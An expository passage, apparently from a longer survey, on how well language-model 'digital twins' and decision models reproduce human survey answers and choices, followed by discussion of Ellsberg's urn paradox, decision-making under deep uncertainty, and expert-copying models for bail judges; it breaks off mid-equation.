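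*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews instead. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked about topics such as their life stories and their views on race and policing, and made up follow-up questions as it went. Each twin's prompt contains the person's full transcript, which is about 6,500 words long on average.

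People telling their life stories seldom answer survey questions directly, so the model has to infer many of the answers. Someone may mention being enrolled in school without saying whether they have a boss, but a full-time student probably doesn't have one. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

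### Dividing by the retest

People sometimes answer the same question differently, so both teams repeated their questions a couple of weeks later. In the 2024 results, Park's participants gave the same answer 81% of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Their twins matched 69% of the original answers, or 0.85 of the retest score. Toubia's team tested its twins on 88 questions kept out of the record, mostly bias experiments and decisions about whether to buy a product. The twins scored 72% and the participants' retest scored 82%, a ratio of 0.88.

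The two ratios look alike, but the teams did not mean the same thing by accuracy. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues counted exact matches. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

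Partial credit raises the score of random answers, which was 59% on Toubia's questions, or 0.72 of the retest score. On Park's questions, random guesses would be right only 27% of the time. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the guessing and retest scores the twins closed. Park's twins closed 77% of it and Toubia's 56%. Even this comparison isn't fair, because Park's team asked mainly about attitudes and Toubia's about puzzles and prices.

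Part of each score also does not depend on the interview or the 500 questions. When Park's team gave the model only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology, it still reached 0.71 of the retest score.

### A good score for telling no one apart

Suppose that people's answers spread evenly over a scale of 1 to 5, and a model answers 3 for everybody. It is two points off for the people who say 1 or 5, one point off for those who say 2 or 4, and right about the rest. Its average error is 1.2 points, so

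$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1.2}{4} = 0.70$$

Random answers would be 1.6 points off on average and score 0.60. The model that always answers 3 does clearly better, but it gives the same answer for someone who loves the product as for someone who hates it. A correlation across people reveals this problem. Because the model's answers never vary, researchers normally record the correlation as zero.

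Twins' answers can also correlate better with people's real answers without being any more accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two people of similar background who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only their demographics might answer 3 and 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order. That would be enough for a charity deciding whom to phone first, but not for a doctor who needs to know whether a patient has crossed a threshold.

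### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of twins so far, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They invited the participants in Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The twins then answered the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The team preregistered the studies and outcomes, recording them publicly in advance, so that it could not drop unfavourable results unnoticed.

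| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy, and the remaining 0.002 could easily be chance. The record did help to rank people, but a correlation of about 0.20 is weak. (The correlation of 0.080 without any personal information isn't a mistake. People saw different versions of some questions, and the model responded to the versions.)

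The twins were also of little use for estimating averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, so a stronger model might have done better. The team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1.

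Park's team had reported far higher correlations in 2024, but it calculated them for each person across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so a twin that reproduces this shared pattern will have a high correlation with its human even if it captures nothing particular to that person. Peng's team calculated the correlation for each question across people. Researchers usually want this second measure because they are trying to predict differences between people, such as who is more likely to buy a product.

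### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in how the twins went wrong, and named five. They had not preregistered this part.

- Insufficient individuation: the answers bunch together. They varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, a fault called under-dispersion. Twins with a full record were also closer to the model with no record (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale of 0 to 1) than to their own humans (0.252).
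- Stereotyping: the twins rely too heavily on demographics. Twins with a full record were closer still to the twins that had only 14 demographic facts, with a gap of 0.132. The news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman and not as the woman in question.
- Representation bias: accuracy differs between groups. It was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate habits of religious attendance.
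- Ideological biases: the twins' opinions lean in particular directions. They had more faith than their humans that people are fair, and they were also more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins know too much and reason too well. People tend to like an option more when a slightly worse version of it is also on offer, but the twins did not show this effect.

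The evidence for under-dispersion is solid, but how much it matters depends on what the twins are used for. If people's records are of little help in predicting their answers, the forecasts that minimise squared error are all close to the average. The standard deviation of these forecasts should equal that of people's answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, so with a correlation of 0.2 the forecasts should vary only a fifth as much as the answers. Forecasts bunched near the average can therefore be sensible predictions of individuals. But they simulate a population poorly because they understate how much people differ, as does a program that predicts everyone will take the certain money.

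The gaps are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem. A person's answer also depends on their mood and on how carefully they read the question, and a twin has no information about either. Two forecasts from the same language model will therefore be closer to each other than to the person's actual answer. Twins with and without the full record are nearly equally accurate, which is more convincing evidence of stereotyping.

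The twins had already shown hyper-rationality in the first tests of Twin-2K-500, where they reproduced only about half of the known experimental effects. One experiment tested whether a random number sways people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people gave the right answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins, so there were almost no guesses for the random number to sway.

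Other differences are harder to classify. About 45% of the human participants refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. Only 4% of the twins refused. The twins may have compared the two death rates, as a hyper-rational chooser would. But Toubia and colleagues found that the twins approved of a surgeon's decision whether or not the patient lived, and suspect that the twins may instead trust doctors more than people do.

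The fame of a test also affects the results, as it did with the St Petersburg game. Peng's twins showed the usual preference for default options strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a new one. A researcher who checks twins only against famous findings will therefore overestimate their accuracy.

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. The goal would then be to predict something closer to what a person would endorse with better information, rather than what they do. But a twin's greater trust in vaccines or algorithms could come from the language model rather than from anything the person would conclude on reflection, and the study did not measure what people would conclude.

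### How predictable were the people?

A correlation of 0.20 looks worse if the highest achievable correlation is 1 than if it is 0.3. To estimate what was achievable, Peng's team used XGBoost, a standard program for gradient boosting, the method behind BEAST-GB. XGBoost can predict answers to a new question only after some people have answered it, so the researchers trained it on the answers and records of between 50 and 650 participants and had it predict everyone else's answers.

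Its correlation was still below 0.29 when it had 650 people to learn from. So the records probably contain only limited information about these answers, no matter how good the program is.

The twins had seen nobody's answers to the new questions. XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. A firm that can't afford to survey anyone can't train XGBoost on a new question, but twins might still help it identify which customers are more likely to say yes.

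### Longer records, smaller distortions

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a rewritten version of their study. This version used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave some twins both the interview and the person's other survey answers. On the General Social Survey, these twins matched 72.8% of the person's answers, compared with 60.4% for twins given only demographics. When people retook the survey themselves, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

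They also measured several of the distortions that Peng's team had described:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the choice that earns most in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

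The second row shows that the twins' answers exaggerate how much being conservative predicts a person's other opinions. The longer record removed over half of this excess. The effects in the third row are nearly five times too large, so anyone who used them to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people.

The result on individuation was the reverse of Peng's. Twins with the full record agreed with their own human 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Twins with only demographics agreed with their own human 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

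Some of the differences in accuracy between groups also shrank. With demographics only, accuracy was 7.9 percentage points higher for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. With the full record, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the difference in the groups' own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

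The longer records did not help with the five economic games, which people played for real money. In the trust game, for instance, a player decides how much to give a stranger, who receives three times that amount and may keep it all. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale of 0 to 1, and every kind of twin had an error between 0.27 and 0.29. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 between sessions, so better predictions were possible. The twins with more information were, if anything, worse at ranking people. Park and colleagues think that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. Fine-tuning an open model on participants' answers improved its predictions of attitudes, but it still did poorly on the games, predicting the same choice for almost everyone.

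The two teams probably disagree about individuation largely because they asked different kinds of questions. Park's team predicted some survey answers from other answers in the same survey, and a person's view on one welfare programme is a good clue to their view on another. Peng's team asked about new topics, such as creativity and hidden fees. The teams also used different language models. Three members of Park's team founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

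### Twins from data that already exist

Few firms can pay a thousand customers for two-hour interviews, but many have years of old survey answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested whether such answers could be used instead. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned the same households for decades about topics such as work, family and spending. They built twins of 500 people from this data and tested them on 183 questions missing from the twins' records.

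The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times that in the Columbia study. The most likely reason is that a panel's questions are related, so somebody's job and family can be used to predict a lot about their income and how they spend their time. The correlation would probably be lower for a question about a product nobody has seen before.

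Kinzinger and Hartmann also compared ways of building the twins. When the twins had a person's full record, a plain list of past questions and answers gave better accuracy than a written portrait. Letting the model reason before answering improved the ranking of people but not the accuracy. They also sorted the questions by how much people's answers varied, because a question that everyone answers the same way doesn't help tell people apart. The most varied three quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit, while adding the last quarter made the prompts much longer and helped only a little.

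*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used a larger group, 6,276 members of a Dutch panel. The year 2023 divides the history that the model receives from the answers it has to predict. This is close to how a firm would use twins to predict next year's answers from last year's. The study kept only questions that make sense by themselves, which excludes common follow-up questions such as "and how often did you do that?"

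### Getting the crowd right without the individuals

Many uses of simulated answers don't require predicting what each person will say. A central bank that wants to know how households would use a rise in income needs only the shares that would save it, spend it or pay off debts. The usual method is to ask a language model once for each imaginary household, but the answers are under-dispersed, meaning they vary less than real households' answers would.

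Decision models take a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for every option at once, which avoids asking one household at a time. A decision model can give 70% to the certain 45 dollars and 30% to the coin toss, whereas a language model that favours the 45 dollars may pick it 100 times out of 100. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, which also contains the experiment with job seekers, compared ten decision models with eight language models in two further settings.

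One was a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asked households what they would do with 10% more or 10% less income and offered seven possible answers to each question. The four leading decision models matched the spread of people's answers better than any language model, and were about as good at picking typical answers. All but two of the language models did worse than a program that always gives each answer an equal share.

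The other setting was a set of economic games in which players choose a number, such as how many of 100 boxes to open when one hides a bomb that wipes out their winnings. The decision models again came closer to the overall spread of human choices, but this time the language models were much better at giving typical answers. Some scored higher than people on that test, where a program can do well by giving the most common answer every time.

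Equal shares was hard to beat in the games, partly because people's choices were sometimes spread almost evenly. The researchers tried each of the four leading decision models with two answer formats. Five of the eight combinations beat equal shares on spread, by at most 2.4% of the scale, and three lost to it, one of them by 7.2%. So a good part of the decision models' advantage over language models in these games may come from spreading their answers widely rather than from predicting where people's answers fall. The decision models had still learned something, because they gave typical answers more often than equal shares did.

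They are also fast and cheap to run. Jev, one of the four, was between 10 and 100 times faster than the language models, which matters to an economist simulating a city of millions. But the study compared groups rather than individuals, even in the spending survey, where each model received the age, income and other details of 1,000 real respondents. An insurer might use such a model to estimate how many customers will drop a policy after a price rise, but would have no evidence yet that it can predict which ones.

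## Unknown odds: Ellsberg's urns and choice under deep uncertainty

In most of the experiments described so far, people could read the odds on a screen or learn about them by trial. CPC18 left the odds out of some gambles but still listed the payoffs. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall has neither the odds nor a list of payoffs, and it gets only one try. Economists have long argued over whether people in that position still act as if they had assigned probabilities, and much of the argument concerns Ellsberg's urns.

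### The three-colour urn

The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone is about to draw one ball. In 1961, Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, offered his readers two pairs of bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Pair 1: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
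| Pair 2: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Pair 2: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second. These bets have known odds, 1 in 3 and 2 in 3. The bets they turn down have unknown odds, which could be anything from zero to 2 in 3 for black and from 1 in 3 to certainty for red or yellow.

Suppose that somebody who chooses this way has probabilities $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$ in mind for the three colours, and maximises expected utility. Let the prize be worth 1 to them and nothing be worth 0. Their two choices then imply

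$$p_R > p_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y$$

Subtracting $p_Y$ from both sides of the second inequality leaves $p_B > p_R$, which contradicts the first, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. A dislike of risk can't explain them, because every bet pays one of the same two amounts. A suspicion that the urn contains hardly any black balls can't explain them either, because it would justify choosing not only red in the first pair but also red or yellow in the second.

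The choices conflict with a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain rules acts as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility, even if nobody has told them any odds. Under one of his rules, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both pay the same. Within each pair of bets, both options pay the same if the ball is yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so a person who chooses red in one should choose red or yellow in the other.

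Ellsberg collected answers only informally, but later experiments confirmed the pattern. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 such studies, in which the median share of people who avoided ambiguity was 59%.

Ellsberg gave his respondents time to reconsider in the light of Savage's rules, and a number of them kept their choices, so carelessness alone doesn't explain those choices. Savage was among them, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. For such a person, a model of what they do and a model of what they would endorse on reflection should give the same pair of bets. Only a model meant to be correct by Savage's standard should give a different answer.

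### Judging each bet by its worst case

In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows Ellsberg's choices. A person who has too little information to settle on one set of probabilities keeps a whole collection of them, $C$, and values each bet $f$ by the lowest expected utility that any member of the collection gives it:

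$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s))$$

Here $s$ stands for the possible results, which are the three colours. If $C$ contains every mixture with one third red balls, and we count dollars at face value, the bets come out as follows:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 |

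Red beats black by 33.3 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 66.7 to 33.3. The rule avoids the contradiction by using different probabilities for different bets. It scores black as if the urn contained no black balls, and red or yellow as if it contained 60 black balls.

One consequence is odd, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out. Red or yellow is worth no more than red alone, although it wins whenever red wins and also when the ball is yellow. The tie disappears if the person rules out the most extreme mixtures. Ellsberg's own rule has the same effect. It mixes the worst case with the person's best guess, according to their confidence $\rho$ in that guess:

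$$V = \rho \times \text{best guess} + (1-\rho) \times \text{worst case}$$

The natural best guess is 30 black balls and 30 yellow. With $\rho = 1/4$, a bet on black is worth 8.3 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 41.7, which is now more than a bet on red. If seeing a few balls from the urn then raises the person's confidence, $\rho$, to 3/4, these values rise to 25 and 58.3. The person still prefers the bets with known odds, but would pay more than before for the other two.

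Ellsberg noticed that a rule of this kind favours whatever people are already doing, because the risks of a familiar routine seem well known, perhaps wrongly, while those of an innovation are clearly uncertain.

### Where the worst-case rule fails

People do not always avoid unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, and another holds 100 balls of the same colours in unknown numbers. If drawing a red ball wins 100 dollars, the worst-case rule favours the known urn, because the other may contain no red balls. Ellsberg expected a significant number of people to choose the unknown urn, hoping that it offered a chance well above 10%. Machina and Siniscalchi cite several experiments in which people preferred unknown odds when the chance of winning was small. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people and found the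 usual aversion to unknown odds for gains of moderate likelihood. For losses and unlikely gains, people were mostly neutral or preferred the unknown odds.

A rival rule handles this better by also considering the best case:

$$V = \alpha \times \text{worst case} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best case}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, betting on red in the unknown ten-colour urn is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40, compared with 10 for the known urn. In the three-colour urn, black is worth 26.7 against 33.3 for red, and red or yellow is worth 60 against 66.7 for black or yellow. One value of $\alpha$ therefore produces both the attraction to small unknown chances and Ellsberg's pair of choices, though 40 dollars is surely too much for a long shot. A fitted $\alpha$ is also hard to interpret, because in the three-colour problem someone with $\alpha = 2/3$ makes the same choices as someone who considers only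 worst cases but is sure that at least 20 of the 90 balls are black.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested the rival rule on 154 people, who each divided many budgets among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three events. One event had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way, as black and yellow do. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was usually just above one half, which suggests a mild average aversion to ambiguity. The rule better described 43% of people, while another 45% were better described as treating all three events as equally likely. Giving every simulated person the same rule would therefore misrepresent nearly half of the real people, whichever rule the modeller chose.

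Another set of experiments is harder for any of these rules to explain, because in them the unknown odds could only help. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, asked 708 Americans to value a game in which they drew a ball, put it back and drew again, winning 3 dollars if the colours matched. An urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls gives a 50% chance. Any other mixture gives a better one. For example, 60 red and 40 blue gives

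$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

The worst case for an unknown mixture is therefore 50%, so the two urns are equally good under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Under the rule with $\alpha$, the unknown urn is better unless $\alpha$ is 1. Yet about half of the participants valued the known urn more highly, and on average people would pay 8.5% more for it.

In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), 27 participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mix of green and yellow balls. Before any draw, they had to say how they would bet after seeing two sample balls from the unknown urn. If one sample is green and the other yellow, the two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so a person who plans to bet on green after one order and yellow after the other will win exactly 50% of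 the time. A bet on white wins 49% of the time, but 17 of the 27 participants planned to bet on white after both orders.

Confusion probably explains some of these choices. Jabarian and Lazarus report that such choices became less common in the smaller study after people watched explanatory videos. But their own participants preferred the more uneven of two unknown urns, so they seem to have understood that an uneven mixture helps. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself, not only because it might lead to something worse.

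### A language model and the unknown urn

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and an unknown mixture with the same expected value. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, showed near-complete ambiguity aversion. When the odds were known, it closely followed expected value. It was therefore more cautious than people when the odds were unknown and less cautious when they were known.

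The test does not show how strongly the model prefers known odds. A player who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either option, so a slight tendency to pick the familiar "50/50" could decide every choice. Ellsberg found that many people would still choose the known urn when he lowered its winning share to 49 in 100. Offering language models a known chance of 49%, then 45%, then 40% would show how much of their chance of winning they would give up to know the odds. Ellsberg's puzzle is also so famous that a model may have learned the usual human answer from its training text, as seems to have happened with the St Petersburg game.

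Tak and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect of sadness, which makes people less averse to ambiguity. Using the prompt to induce sadness made the model slightly more averse, but altering its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness made it less averse, as happens in people.

### The Bayesian reply

Savage's followers, usually called Bayesians, reply that a person can always assign a probability. *On rereading Savage* (2021) does so for the urn. Nothing favours black over yellow, so the expected number of black balls is 30 and the chance of drawing one is 1/3, the same as for red. Someone who accepts this should not mind which bet they get in either pair. Ellsberg imagined an impatient Bayesian objecting that the cautious chooser had already counted the bad possibilities in forming a best guess and was now counting them again.

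Howard Raiffa admitted to feeling the pull of Ellsberg's choices, but he argued against them. Machina and Siniscalchi call his argument the standard one. If you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, you should prefer a coin toss between your two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets you rejected. In the toss between your favourites, a red ball pays if the coin chose the bet on red, and a black or yellow ball pays if it chose the other bet. You therefore win half the time whatever the urn contains. The same is true of the rejected bets, so the two coin tosses are identical and you have no reason to prefer either.

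Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that a preference between bets need not carry over to mixtures of them. The coin removes the ambiguity from the rejected bets, and ambiguity was the reason for rejecting them. This is consistent, but the two sides disagree about whether it is sensible.

*On rereading Savage* also warns that valuing each bet by its worst case can lead to a sure loss. A bet on black and a bet on red or yellow are together worth a certain 100 dollars, because exactly one of them always wins. Somebody who owns both and values them separately by their worst cases might sell the first for 1 dollar and the second for 34. They would avoid the loss if they considered everything they owned before selling anything, because the worst case for the pair is 100 dollars.

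Bayesians also have a practical method for finding the probability. They offer a person a choice between a prize if a black ball is drawn and the same prize with a known chance, then adjust that chance until the person doesn't mind which they get. This always produces a number, but the answers may not follow the rules of probability. A person who follows Ellsberg's rule with $\rho = 1/4$ would give 8.3% for black and 41.7% for anything except black, which add up to 50% instead of 100%. A modeller who recorded only the first answer would conclude that the person expected seven or eight black balls.

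### From small worlds to deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. People face risk when they can calculate probabilities, as with dice, or measure them from records, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when they can do neither. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that Knight still expected people facing uncertainty to form an estimate and act on it as they would on known odds. He cared about the distinction because firms can insure against risk, so he saw profit as the reward for bearing uncertainty. He also considered a man faced with an urn of unknown contents, and thought the man would have to treat the colours as equally likely. Ellsberg's respondents would not treat such an urn like one known to hold equal numbers of each colour.

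In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage acknowledged that his theory had limits. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". The first would have a person list every possible state of the world and every plan, then choose one plan for good. Savage thought nobody could do this even for a picnic or a game of chess, so people have to leave some decisions until later. He therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", problems isolated from the rest of life, with a fixed list of possible events and consequences. Ellsberg's urn is a very small world, but many people depart from the theory even there.

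Nobody can supply such a list for the sea wall decision, a situation policy analysts would call deep uncertainty. Engineers may disagree about how fast the ice will melt, and residents about whether safety is worth losing the view. The worst-case rule is of limited help because it also requires a list of outcomes and a set of admissible probabilities for them.

Probabilities are awkward when the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete, because they must add up to one. The economist George Shackle suggested measuring surprise instead. Machina and Siniscalchi give his example of four equally good candidates for a job. Each has a 1 in 4 chance, but nobody would be surprised to see any of them appointed. If four more good candidates apply, each chance falls to 1 in 8, but no appointment would be more surprising than before. Measuring surprise therefore lets a person take a new possibility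 seriously without taking the others less seriously.

### How people choose without odds

A couple is deciding whether to open a café on a street where the city may build a tram line. They do not know how many customers a tram would bring or what else might change. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of how people decide in such cases.

Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people use simple heuristics, rules that deliberately ignore most of the information. The couple might compare two streets on the most informative clue, such as which is busier at breakfast time, and look at other clues only if there is a tie. This can work better than weighing everything, because a complicated formula fitted to a few past cases picks up chance patterns as well as real ones. Gigerenzer often cites DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), who compared 14 ways of calculating an ideal portfolio with splitting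 money equally among the available assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares on new data. This is good evidence that a crude rule can succeed, but it does not show how often people use such rules or how they choose between them.

Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that usually suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw no problems, he went ahead. Otherwise he adjusted the action or considered the next one that came to mind. Somebody who had opened ten cafés might judge a street in the same way. The evidence is largely people's memories of their own decisions, which may be tidier than the decisions were. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular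 and people get enough feedback to learn from it. A couple opening their first café and people planning for the sea level of 2100 have had no such feedback.

*Conviction narrative theory* (Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett, 2023) proposes that in these unfamiliar cases people look for a story that explains what they know, use it to imagine the future, and act if that future feels right. The couple may tell themselves that the tram will bring office workers who will want breakfast, and the story also helps them keep going through a slow first winter. They may have heard the story from friends or the local paper, which would help explain why many people make the same bet at once.

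These accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose the couple learns that the chance of a tram has fallen from 80% to 60%. Someone weighing probabilities should become noticeably less keen. On the narrative account, people tend to act on the most likely story as if it were true, so the news may change little until the tram stops being the most likely outcome. On Klein's account, people take the first option that works, so their choice depends heavily on the order in which options come to mind. The narrative account is the hardest of the three to refute because one can find a story behind almost any decision afterwards, so researchers would have to record people's stories before they choose to test it fairly.

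### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, developed at RAND by Robert Lempert and his colleagues, is a method for making good decisions, not a description of how people decide. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures rather than trying to agree on a forecast. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then try to improve it. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

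A small invented example shows how this might work for the sea wall. Costs are in millions of dollars and include flood damage. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs.

| Plan | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 115 | 55 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Low wall that the town can raise later | 20 | 45 | 75 | 15 |

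The adaptable wall is never the cheapest plan, but it never costs more than 15 million above the cheapest. Analysts using robust methods would then ask what beliefs would justify another plan. If a small and a medium rise are equally likely, the adaptable wall has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a large rise is between about 16% and 65%. Two engineers who put that chance at 20% and 60% can agree on the wall while still disagreeing about the probability. A Bayesian can use the same table and will also choose the wall if their probability is in that range.

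Real studies use hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures, but a plan can still look robust only because nobody thought of the future that would ruin it. The choice also depends on which plans are compared. Suppose the town considers only the low wall and the high wall. The high wall has the smaller maximum regret, 50 against 55. Then someone proposes sandbags, which would cost nothing after a small rise, 90 after a medium one and 300 after a large one. Sandbags have by far the largest maximum regret, but they lower the best possible cost of a small rise to zero. This raises the high wall's maximum regret to 60, so the low wall now has the smallest.

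A follower of Savage would find it absurd that a plan someone rejects can reverse how they rank the other two. The economist Nehring disagrees, arguing that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than avoid ambiguity, and that robust choices may legitimately depend on which options are available. If he is right, anyone training a model on human decisions would have to record the plans people rejected as well as the one they chose.

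### What a model builder lacks

Deep uncertainty removes much of what made the lottery models possible. A softmax choice rule divides 100% probability among a fixed list of options, but a town planning its flood defences may spend half its effort coming up with the options, such as a wall that can be raised later. A model that is given a finished list skips this work. If the model writes its own list, someone has to decide whether its "temporary barrier" is the same plan as the council's "phased defence".

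Real decisions under deep uncertainty also lack repeated trials. In the experiments behind BEAST, many students made the same choices repeatedly, but a town builds its sea wall once. Other towns have different coastlines, budgets and politics, so their decisions don't answer the same question. Without many answers to one question, researchers can't measure how much people disagree, so they can't estimate a noise ceiling. They can get many answers by giving a hundred people an invented scenario, but the scenario supplies facts, and sometimes options, that real decision-makers would have to find for themselves.

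The outcome also doesn't show whether the decision was right. If the sea hardly rises, the high wall will look like a waste of 50 million dollars, though it may have been a reasonable choice when the council made it. A model trained to match good outcomes would therefore learn partly from decisions that were merely lucky. Training it to match trusted people instead avoids that problem, but the model then copies their mistakes.

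Even a faithful record of probabilities may leave out part of a judgement. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a physician whose patient visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to abuse at home. The physician could estimate the probability of an infection, and better tests would improve the estimate. The physician is also unsure how to interpret the complaints, whether asking directly would endanger the patient, and what to write in the record. More data would not settle all of this, because competent people can interpret the same situation differently and professional standards change. A teacher faces the same difficulty with an essay on a religious theme that may show either cultural bias or a gap in the analysis.

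Delacroix and colleagues argue that a percentage hides this kind of uncertainty. A number directs attention to one variable, whereas doubt about what is going on can lead a professional to look more widely. They fear that people who work with systems that report only numbers will gradually lose the habit of looking more widely. They propose that professions decide together how AI systems should express doubt. For example, a system could mark which of its comments on an essay concern grammar and which concern a contested interpretation.

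A Bayesian could fairly answer that abuse either is or isn't taking place, and that its probability would be useful to the physician. Delacroix and colleagues support their claim that figures make professionals less perceptive with examples rather than an experiment. But their argument is stronger about what to write in the record, because no later discovery would reveal the right answer as a test reveals an infection. If a data set contains only the physician's estimate of 30%, a model trained on it can learn how likely physicians think abuse is, but not that two physicians who both said 30% disagreed about whether to ask.

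## Bail judges: copying the decision or predicting the outcome

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a model trained to copy an expert can avoid some of the expert's mistakes. Bail hearings offer a rare chance to measure how much this helps, because court records show what each judge decided and, for many defendants, what happened next. Researchers can use the same records to train one model to copy the judge's decisions and another to predict the defendant's behaviour.

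### A formula that beats the expert it copies

Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic, based on 11 personality-test scores per patient. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, these formulas still agreed with the actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did.

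This is possible because a judgement mixes a policy with other influences. The policy is how the psychologist usually weighs the scores. The other influences might include tiredness, or the patient whose file came just before. The formula keeps the policy and drops the rest. If $R$ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula's, then

$$r_{\text{expert}} = R\, r_{\text{formula}} + \sqrt{1-R^2}\; r_{\text{rest}}$$

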